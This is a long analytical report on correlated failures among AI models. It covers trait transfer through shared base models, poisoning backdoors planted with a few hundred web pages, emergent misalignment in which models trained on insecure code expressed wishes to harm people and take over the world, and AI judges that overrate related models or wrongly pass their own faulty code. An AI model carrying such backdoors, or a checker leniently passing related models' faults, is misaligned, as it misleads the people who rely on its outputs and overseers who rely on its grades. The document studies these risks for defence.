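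In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is too fragile to pass traits on reliably. They did not find it in Llama 3.1. In Qwen it depended on the settings of LoRA, the lighter form of training that Harvey used for Tenet, and it disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the system instructions. One student model named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the instructions used in its training, and 12.9% of the time with none.

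Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree about LoRA because they produced the effect while retraining all the weights of a small model. They also found the most important exceptions to the rule about shared bases. They trained students on number lists from teachers related to the students in different ways, and counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did.

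| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
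| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base makes a large difference to transfer, though it isn't strictly necessary. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it weakened the students' general language ability.

The advantage of a shared base was much less consistent when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of them the unrelated teacher had a larger effect than a teacher with the student's own base. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, so the signal is less hidden than it sounds. When Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's most likely tokens and removed the animal names, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

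Hidden traits are most likely to pass through ordinary text when one model is trained on another's output and both have the same base model. Inkling learned from Kimi's text but has its own base, so it could easily have picked up visible habits but is less likely to have picked up hidden ones. The risk may be higher when a developer uses one version of a model to write training data for the next version on the same base. Grouping by developer would catch that case, but only because the developer's models also share weights.

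### Web pages that many developers use

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by publishing it on web pages that many developers collect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that bigger models are not safer from this attack, even though a fixed number of bad pages makes up a smaller share of their data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger.

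In these tests, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' data, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest models'. When the team trained an existing Llama model further, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the number of clean ones, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

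If 250 such pages entered the collections of five developers, the models of all five could have the same backdoor. Those models would share no lineage and perhaps no architecture, so a buyer who chose two of them for variety would gain no protection against it. Differences in how the developers clean their data might protect some of them. A developer whose filters discarded 150 of the pages would be left with 100, which was too few to create the backdoor in the experiment. A developer's base models often learn from the same cleaned data, so the developer's name is some guide to which models are affected. Models derived from an affected base model could then inherit the backdoor through its weights.

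Gibberish is easy to measure but not very dangerous. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a base model into a product, though in one of their tests, more clean training slowly weakened a backdoor. Hu and colleagues did test survival, but their most alarming results required poisoning 0.1% of the training data. That is about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained. When Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, their largest model's success rate stayed above zero, a much weaker result than 92.7%. These two papers do not show that 250 web pages can reliably take over a finished agent.

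Adding clean data can make a hidden flaw more likely to appear. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a planted behaviour appeared at most 2% of the time after training on poisoned examples alone, but more than 70% of the time after training on those examples mixed with 20 times as many clean ones. Only some kinds of clean data had this effect, and general instruction data by itself did not.

### Training methods that many developers use

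Developers also copy each other's methods, so the same training mistake could damage unrelated models. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model's answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world.

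Researchers have since produced the effect in the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). The weakness is therefore shared across families, but it isn't universal. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became clearly worse. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both training runs. Three others did so in one run, and the rest in neither.

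The two consistent cases come from rival developers and have separate lineages, but both are large, with more than 200 billion weights. The content of the training matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which a Qwen model with 32 billion weights showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, but showed it in about 42% of tests after training on medical data. Lineage may still play some part, because *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helps to predict its behaviour afterwards. But for finding out which products are at risk, asking what each vendor trained on, and for how long, would be more useful than grouping the products by developer, lineage or architecture.

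Stopping training early can also help. Models usually learned the coding task before they began to behave badly elsewhere. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped early enough to avoid it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

### Inputs that mislead more than one model

Some flaws stay hidden until someone finds an input that triggers them. Inputs that mislead one model often mislead others, and descent helps predict which ones. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites earlier evidence that inputs designed to mislead a base model work better on its derivatives than inputs designed for unrelated models. Family names are a less reliable guide. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) found similar weaknesses across the GPT models it tested but a marked change between Llama 2 and Llama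 3. If someone discovers a weakness in K3, Harvey therefore has good reason to check Tenet for it promptly.

### American products on Chinese base models

The committee chairs are therefore largely right about backdoors in the weights, but too sweeping about behaviour in general. Cognition could train SWE-1.7 to depart from its Kimi base because it knew what it wanted to change. A vendor can't target a backdoor that it doesn't know exists, and training for some other purpose doesn't reliably remove it. Researchers planted all the backdoors in these experiments themselves, so the results are evidence of what a malicious developer could do, but not evidence that Alibaba or Moonshot has done it.

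The committees' report makes 12 recommendations, including banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Such a ban groups models by the developer's nationality. To protect against a flaw in the weights, it would have to cover derivatives with American names, such as Cursor's Composer 2. It would do much less about poisoned web pages, because an American replacement may have been trained on the same pages. It would also do much less about emergent misalignment, which affected GPT-4o as well as DeepSeek and Qwen.

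The chairs also accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. If they are right, traits could pass from an American model to a Chinese one and back into American products. Visible traits could easily pass this way, but hidden ones probably could not, because the Chinese developers would have been training different base models on text alone.

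Removing a flawed model would also be slow. Airbnb and DoorDash told the investigators that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so a search of purchase records would miss these models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one it had embedded in a larger system could take six months. If someone discovered a backdoor in that model, the company might have to either keep running it for months or switch off whatever depends on it.

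## Whether an AI checker overlooks the faults of related models

Vendors increasingly leave the search for flaws in a model's work to AI checkers, which are models that grade, review or monitor the output of other models. The main reason is the volume of work to check. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that programmers with AI tools write more code than their colleagues can inspect. AI checkers can also be good at finding flaws. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested them on a set of bugs, and the best one caught 71.9%, while human reviewers had caught about half.

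A checker may be less useful if it is related to the model it checks. Both models may have learned the same falsehood, in which case the checker will not flag an answer that repeats it. The checker may also give higher marks to writing that resembles its own. Either problem could have affected Harvey's Tenet, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 graded Tenet's work during training.

### How shared mistakes raise a score

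A judge can overrate related models without any tendency to favour them. Suppose a judge has no answer key, so it marks an answer right whenever it would have given the same answer itself. On a test of 100 questions, the judge itself would answer 80 correctly.

| Model being judged | Right answers | Right answers the judge shares | Wrong answers the judge shares | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
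| Weaker, unrelated | 60 | 55 | 9 | 64 |
| Weaker, related | 60 | 55 | 13 | 68 |
| Stronger | 95 | 79 | 3 | 82 |

The two weaker models are equally accurate, but the related one scores four points more because it repeats more of the judge's mistakes. The stronger model loses 13 points, mainly because the judge rejects 16 correct answers that differ from its own. The judge would give a perfect model a score of only 80.

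Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real test results. They used the most accurate model from each developer on the HELM leaderboard as a judge and scored the other models against its answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. They advise developers to check a judge against true answers for each model it will grade. Their judges compared only final answers. If a judge also read the reasoning, it might notice an error it would have made itself, or the reasoning might make the error more convincing.

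Goel and colleagues tested judges that did read the answers. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, once with multiple-choice options and once without. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice results to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA score with each judge. CAPA measures how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84.

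Accuracy explains part of this, because weak models deserve low scores and also tend to be less similar to a capable judge. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and scores was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Similarity therefore accounted for roughly 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy did not explain.

These differences can change which model looks better. A Qwen judge with 72 billion weights marked 71% of answers correct for a Qwen model a tenth of its size and 67% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. When the questions were multiple choice, Llama answered 51% correctly and the small Qwen model 41%. Goel and colleagues caution that they have shown a correlation and haven't proved that similarity raises scores. To prove that, they would have to make a model less like its judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a good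 way to do so.

### Judges that prefer familiar writing

Researchers first noticed favouritism in models that graded their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that linked a judge's preference for its own text to its ability to recognise that text. It also cites evidence that judges favour models trained on text the judges wrote. If so, a Kimi judge might favour Inkling, which was trained on text Kimi wrote.

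A model may also rank its own answer first because that answer is the best. To separate bias from quality, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) compared how different judges ranked the same answer in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. They gave 620 questions from practising American doctors to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of their competitors, but the other judges also ranked them highly, so its bias was only about one place in the ranking.

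On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for one of the Qwen models to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other OpenAI model had the second highest, at 2.22. This is a particular problem for medical research because OpenAI's models are the most popular judges in medical AI benchmarks, according to a review that Ansari and colleagues cite.

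Judges also ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues do not claim this as a separate family effect, because the average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. But if judges had favoured only their own answers, including the sibling's answer should have lowered the average to about 0.6. So the result suggests that judges favoured their siblings' answers almost as much as their own.

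Hiding the models' names does not remove the bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. They suspect that the judges respond to style, formatting or habits of reasoning. But a judge may also favor its own answer because it agrees with the medical opinion in it, and the team has not finished comparing the judges' rankings with those of doctors.

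In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) isolated the family effect by never letting a judge score its own answers. They used models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. Judges chose answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more often than other judges chose the same answers, counting ties as half. A simpler measure, which looked only at how each judge treated different families, made the Qwen judge seem very biased and the Yi judge almost neutral, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Comparing judges on the same answers showed a bias of 7.6 points for both.

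Familiar wording seems to explain much of the family effect. On average, the judges gave each token in their own family's text about twice the probability they gave tokens in other text. Allowing for this difference in predictability reduced the effect by 61%. Pombal and colleagues found a weaker link between predictability and self-preference, which was more closely related to answer length and the judge's ability to recognise its own work. Answer order was a worse problem than family bias for Awuni and colleagues' judges. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs.

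The evidence from models that judge images is weaker. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a preference in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models, but if each result were a coin toss, nine or more pairings would show a preference about 7% of the time.

Clear criteria leave less room for taste, but they do not remove the bias. Pombal and colleagues had judges decide whether programs would pass particular tests, without running them, and then looked at the tests that the programs had failed. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely. The largest Qwen model showed no such bias. GPT-5's rare failures may be harder to spot, but its ratio was still between 7 and 15 in most comparisons of similarly difficult cases. The team found similar patterns between models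 of the same family. The misunderstanding that led a model to write a bug may also make the buggy program look correct to it, which seems a more likely explanation for these errors than style.

### Reviewers from the same family and from others

A checker is useful if the answers it accepts are more often right than the answers it started with. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this improvement the verifier gain:

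gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If a checker accepts 54 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, 77% of the 70 accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 percentage points. If a more lenient checker accepts 57 right answers and 28 wrong ones, 67% of the 85 accepted answers are right, a gain of only 7 points.

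Lu and colleagues studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Checkers from another family generally produced the largest gains, and models checking their own answers produced the smallest. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking. More capable models were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

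Their definition of a family is so narrow that Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 count as different families, as do a base model and versions of it with further training. Some of the "cross-family" pairs therefore shared a developer or even a base model, which may have hidden part of the benefit of an unrelated checker. Besides shared blind spots, a second look by the same model can add little because the model has already checked its work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, which suggests that it had usually done so.

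Results from code review are more mixed, because reviewers differ in skill as well as in how closely they are related to the model that wrote the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewers could read the programs but not run them.

| Writer | Solved without review | Solved after Claude's review | Solved after GPT-5.5's review |
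|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5's programs improved more when Claude reviewed them than when GPT-5.5 did, as expected if unrelated reviewers catch more faults. But Claude's programs got worse under GPT-5.5's review, which repaired 3 of them and broke 13 that had worked. Claude was the better programmer, so its advantage as a reviewer may have come from skill rather than from being unrelated. The instructions may also have encouraged needless changes, because the reviewer always had to submit a complete program.

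How well a related model checks may also depend on the type of work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Reviewers scored higher for finding more errors and raising fewer false alarms. On code, a fresh session of Claude scored 40.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 37.2%. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Claude scored 24.5%. Song suggests that the model that wrote a program may understand its structure better, while a different model has different expectations of a document. These comparisons are small, and Claude planted the errors, which might have made them easier for Claude to find.

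Song also found that one review from Claude and one from GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews from Claude. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews from GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker unrelated model, scored slightly lower than Claude did in a fresh session.

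*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested judges on wrong programs written by a small Qwen model, and a larger Qwen model rejected more of them than an unrelated model did. The small model accepted about 45% of its own wrong programs. The larger Qwen model accepted 26%, while Google's Gemma 3, which is unrelated and several times larger than the small model, accepted 60%. When all three had to approve a program, 16% of the wrong ones still got through, compared with the roughly 7% expected if their mistakes had been independent. Some of the bugs evidently fooled judges from both families.

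Changing the auditor's model family also made little difference in a fact-checking system. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, replacing a Qwen auditor with a Gemma one changed the share of correct verdicts by less than three percentage points, which was within the margin of error. As mentioned earlier, these Gemma and Qwen models make very similar errors, so the switch added little independence.

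Reviewers from every family struggle with some faults. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models review code by coding agents, including code that rested on a false assumption. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The three OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Switching from a Claude reviewer to an OpenAI one would therefore mostly replace missed faults with false alarms.

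### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Models also supply the labels or grades that other models learn from, so the first model's blind spots can limit what the second learns. Goel and colleagues studied this in weak-to-strong training, where a larger model learns from a smaller model's labels. Researchers use this setup to study how people or older models might supervise more capable systems.

The team tested 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. On average, the students began with 75.1% accuracy and the supervisors, which had already trained on the task, had 79.2%. After training on the supervisors' labels, the students outperformed the supervisors, reaching 82.5%.

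Students gained more on tasks where their errors overlapped less with the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this relationship came from differences in accuracy, since a supervisor that is far better at a task has more to teach. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which was still statistically significant.

To find out where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues trained another copy of each student on the correct answers. On questions that this copy got wrong and the supervisor got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time, apparently using knowledge it had picked up from the supervisor. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the copy got right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, using knowledge it already had. A supervisor with the same gaps as its student can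 still help the student use its existing knowledge, but has little new knowledge to pass on.

### When an unrelated checker is worth having

Whether a judge is related to the model it grades matters less when the judge has a known answer to compare with. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026), a test of workplace agents, replaced a GPT judge with a Claude one and got the same ranking of five systems. The GPT judge gave Claude's answers a larger advantage than the Claude judge did. *User as Code* (2026) re-marked 7,700 answers from two memory tests with a judge from another family, and on one of the tests the two judges almost always agreed.

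A detailed marking guide can have a similar effect. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers an average of 0.874 and those of Claude Sonnet 5 an average of 0.886. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, also found no strong sign that judges favoured their own families. Pombal and colleagues' results show the limit of this approach. Their judges had exact requirements for each program but still had to work out whether it met them, which running the program would have shown.

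For that reason, Cognition can worry less about which model reviews SWE-2's code if it also runs good tests, at least for the faults those tests cover. Mathematics and logic also suit AI checkers, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Lu and colleagues found smaller gains on questions of fact, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as the model that answered. A related checker is most likely to be a problem there, because it may have the same gap in knowledge and no other way to discover the error.

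Legal work often has no automatic test either. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that such work needs a qualified practitioner's assessment. Harvey's expert checklist probably limits how much K2.6's stylistic preferences affect its grades, but K2.6 must still judge whether Tenet's work satisfies each point. An unrelated grader of similar ability would be safer, though a much weaker one could easily miss more than K2.6 does. Harvey could compare graders by having lawyers mark a sample of Tenet's work and giving the same sample to K2.6 and an unrelated model. The better grader would catch more of the mistakes the lawyers found without rejecting much more of the good work.

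## Whether combining different models makes a system more reliable

A checker accepts or rejects another model's work. Companies can also give several models the same task and combine their answers, usually by majority vote. If the models make different mistakes, the right answers should usually outnumber the wrong ones. Software engineers tested this idea in the 1980s on programs written by people, and researchers have recently tested it on programs written by AI.

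### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence system

In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, all N run on the same input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. The method depends on the programs failing independently. If three programs each failed once in 1,000 cases, and their failures were independent, a majority vote would fail only about three times in a million.

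Supporters based ambitious proposals on this kind of arithmetic. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports that some argued engineers need not check test results by hand if two versions agreed. Others argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, or even that hobbyists could supply the software by mail order.

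Knight and Leveson tested the assumption by having 27 students at two American universities write the same program, a simple anti-missile system that reads simulated radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests.

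Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 joint failures, about a tenth of the actual number.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all appeared in programs from both universities, so the students had not simply learned the same errors from the same teachers. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. The most experienced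 real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as other students.

Knight and Leveson had tested only one problem, with short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. They concluded that N-version programming could be less reliable than the theory predicted, but not that it was useless. They advised against relying on it where lives were at stake until more evidence was available. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

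Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that software versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems need. Suppose two versions would fail together once in a billion runs if their failures were independent. A test of a million runs would almost certainly record no joint failures, and it would probably record none even if the true rate were ten times higher.

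### Why programmers who never meet make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, calculated how often separately written versions of a program would fail together solely because some inputs are harder than others. Their calculation uses one quantity, θ(x), which is the share of all the programmers who might have done the job whose versions would fail on input x. Harder inputs have a higher θ.

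1. A version by a randomly chosen programmer fails on input x with probability θ(x).
2. Averaging over all the inputs that arise in use gives the failure rate of a typical version, E[θ].
3. Two randomly chosen programmers work separately, so both of their versions fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x).
4. Averaging that over all inputs gives the rate at which the two versions fail together, E[θ²].

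By the definition of variance, this joint rate is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The squared average is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent, and the variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. A variance can't be negative, so two versions fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The actual rate equals the independent rate only if every input that arises in use is equally hard, which is very unlikely for a real problem.

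Suppose half of all possible versions fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and none fail on the other 99%. A typical version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025% of inputs. But they fail together on a quarter of the hardest 1%, which is 0.25% of all inputs, or 100 times as often.

The table compares this case with three others in which a typical version also fails on 0.5% of inputs. The last column shows how often a vote among three versions fails because at least two of them are wrong.

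| Hard inputs | Share of versions that fail on them | One version fails | Two versions both fail | Vote of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs equally | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| 5% of inputs | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 1% of inputs | 50% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| 0.625% of inputs | 80% | 0.5% | 0.40% | 0.56% |

An engineer who tested one version could not tell these cases apart, but the vote is about 67 times as reliable as a single version in the top row, no better in the third and slightly worse in the fourth. Adding versions in the fourth case reduces reliability further, because most members of a larger group are more likely to fail together on the hard inputs.

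Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions come from the same pool of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods, and showed that using different methods can make simultaneous failures less likely. If method A finds inputs hard to the degree θA and method B to the degree θB, the rate at which one version of each fails together is

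E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs, zero if there is no relationship, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. With a negative covariance, a mixed pair fails together less often than an independent pair would. Suppose half of method A's versions fail on the same 1% of inputs, and half of method B's fail on a completely different 1%. Two versions by method A fail together on 0.25% of inputs, while a mixed pair never does. If instead half of B's 1% overlaps with A's, the mixed pair fails together on 0.125% of inputs, which is 50 times the independent rate.

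Combining different AI models can improve reliability a great deal, a little or not at all. The effect depends on whether models from different developers tend to fail on different inputs, which only experiments can determine.

### The missile experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with Knight and Leveson's original specification, using AI agents instead of students. The five coding tools were Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and OpenCode, which ran Qwen and Gemma models. The researchers made 69 attempts with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed 200 acceptance tests. Of those, 27 then handled a million inputs without failing, a much higher share than the students' six out of 27.

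Few buyers could arrange a more varied set of programs, but the failures still overlapped. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times that would be expected if they had failed independently.

Most of the failures came from two conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains the points. Many programs instead calculated the circle through all three points, which can be far larger. For points at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest circle has a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. A program with this fault could wrongly decide that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 2.

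The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several vendors' tools. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same coding tool failed on exactly the same inputs (34 of 52), compared with 55% of pairs from different tools (87 of 158). Using different tools therefore reduced the rate of exact matches by only 10 percentage points. Codex was an exception, since none of its 11 accepted programs failed.

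Ron and colleagues then tested all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs, with each group deciding its output by vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

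One very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, inflates the improvement in the average. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times. The other two members of a trio can outvote such a program, and the worst trio failed only 419 times. But voting doesn't help when two members make the same mistake about circles. If the 48 programs had failed independently at their actual individual rates, the average trio would have failed about 0.3 times in a million, roughly 400 times less often than the observed 131.

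More testing might have achieved as much as voting. A program that fails 419 times in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, but less than a 2% chance of passing 10,000. However, testing requires a trusted source of correct answers. Ron and colleagues had a reference program for this, but many real projects do not. Voting is most useful in those projects because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

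### How much of the possible gain a vote achieves

The missile program is a single problem, so the results could be peculiar to it. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 problems from programming contests, with 12 models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They first discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. They then measured how much of the theoretical benefit of voting the remaining programs delivered:

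effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) ÷ (reliability of the vote if failures were independent − average reliability of its members)

Suppose the members are right 88% of the time on average, and a vote among them is right 91% of the time. If their failures were independent, the vote would be right 95% of the time. The vote improves on the average member by 3 percentage points, compared with 7 under independence, so its effectiveness is 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. A score of 1 means the vote does as well as independence would allow, and 0 means it does no better than its average member.

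| Versions in the vote | Effectiveness with three versions | Effectiveness with five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Overall, five-version votes achieved 0.44 of the possible gain, and average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91. The share of the possible gain was only 0.24 when one model wrote all five versions, so using different models was clearly worthwhile. Changing the prompt made little difference, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions.

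The choice of models mattered more than having two of them. Votes among five versions from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, reached 0.69. Votes among five versions from Ministral 3 and a small Qwen coding model did worse than the average version in the group. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, and GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98.

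Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. The task depended on how values were arranged on a grid, and the programs relied on overall quantities such as the grid's size. Comparing which tests two programs fail can therefore make them look more different than they are, and new inputs could expose the fault they share.

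The study did not include the largest frontier models, and contest problems are simpler than most commercial software. Nogueira and colleagues argue that the simpler problems favor voting, because models are less likely to share a misunderstanding when a problem is clear and self-contained. That is plausible, but vague requirements could also lead models to interpret them differently, which might make their errors less alike.

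### A ceiling for votes and routers

A company with several models doesn't have to hold a vote. It can also use a router, a program that sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, or start with a cheap model and move to an expensive one when the cheap one seems unsure. Chen points out that all these arrangements have the same upper limit. If a system always returns an answer that one of its models gave, it must be wrong whenever every model is wrong:

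highest possible accuracy = 1 − all-fail rate

A system that combines models can improve on its best model's accuracy by at most the share of questions that the best model gets wrong and at least one other gets right. Chen measured this limit with up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7.

| Test | Models | Questions | Questions every model missed | All-fail rate, with 95% interval | Best single model | Ceiling |
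|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (up to 3%) | 84.6% | 100% |

The counts in the fourth column are small, so the rates are rough. The programming figure is based on five problems, so its true value could easily be half or double the estimate. Faulty answer keys may also explain a few of the questions that every model missed.

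The science result seems to strongly favor diversity, largely because the test was multiple-choice. When 52 models choose from a short list of options, at least one will usually pick the right answer by luck. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, every model missed the same 10 of 79 questions, an all-fail rate of 12.7% (interval 6.2% to 22.0%). Multiple-choice results should therefore not reassure a buyer whose models write reports or code.

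Pairwise error correlation is a poor guide to how often all the models in a group will fail together. The average correlation between two models was almost the same in programming (0.27) as in multiple-choice science (0.25), but the all-fail rate was 7.9% in programming and zero in science. As the common-shock example showed, groups with the same pairwise figures can have different all-fail rates. In Chen's results for the mathematics test, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of questions, and the true figure was about 2.5 times higher. The prediction was accurate for two models but became steadily worse as Chen added more, so pairwise figures are least reliable for the companies that have diversified most.

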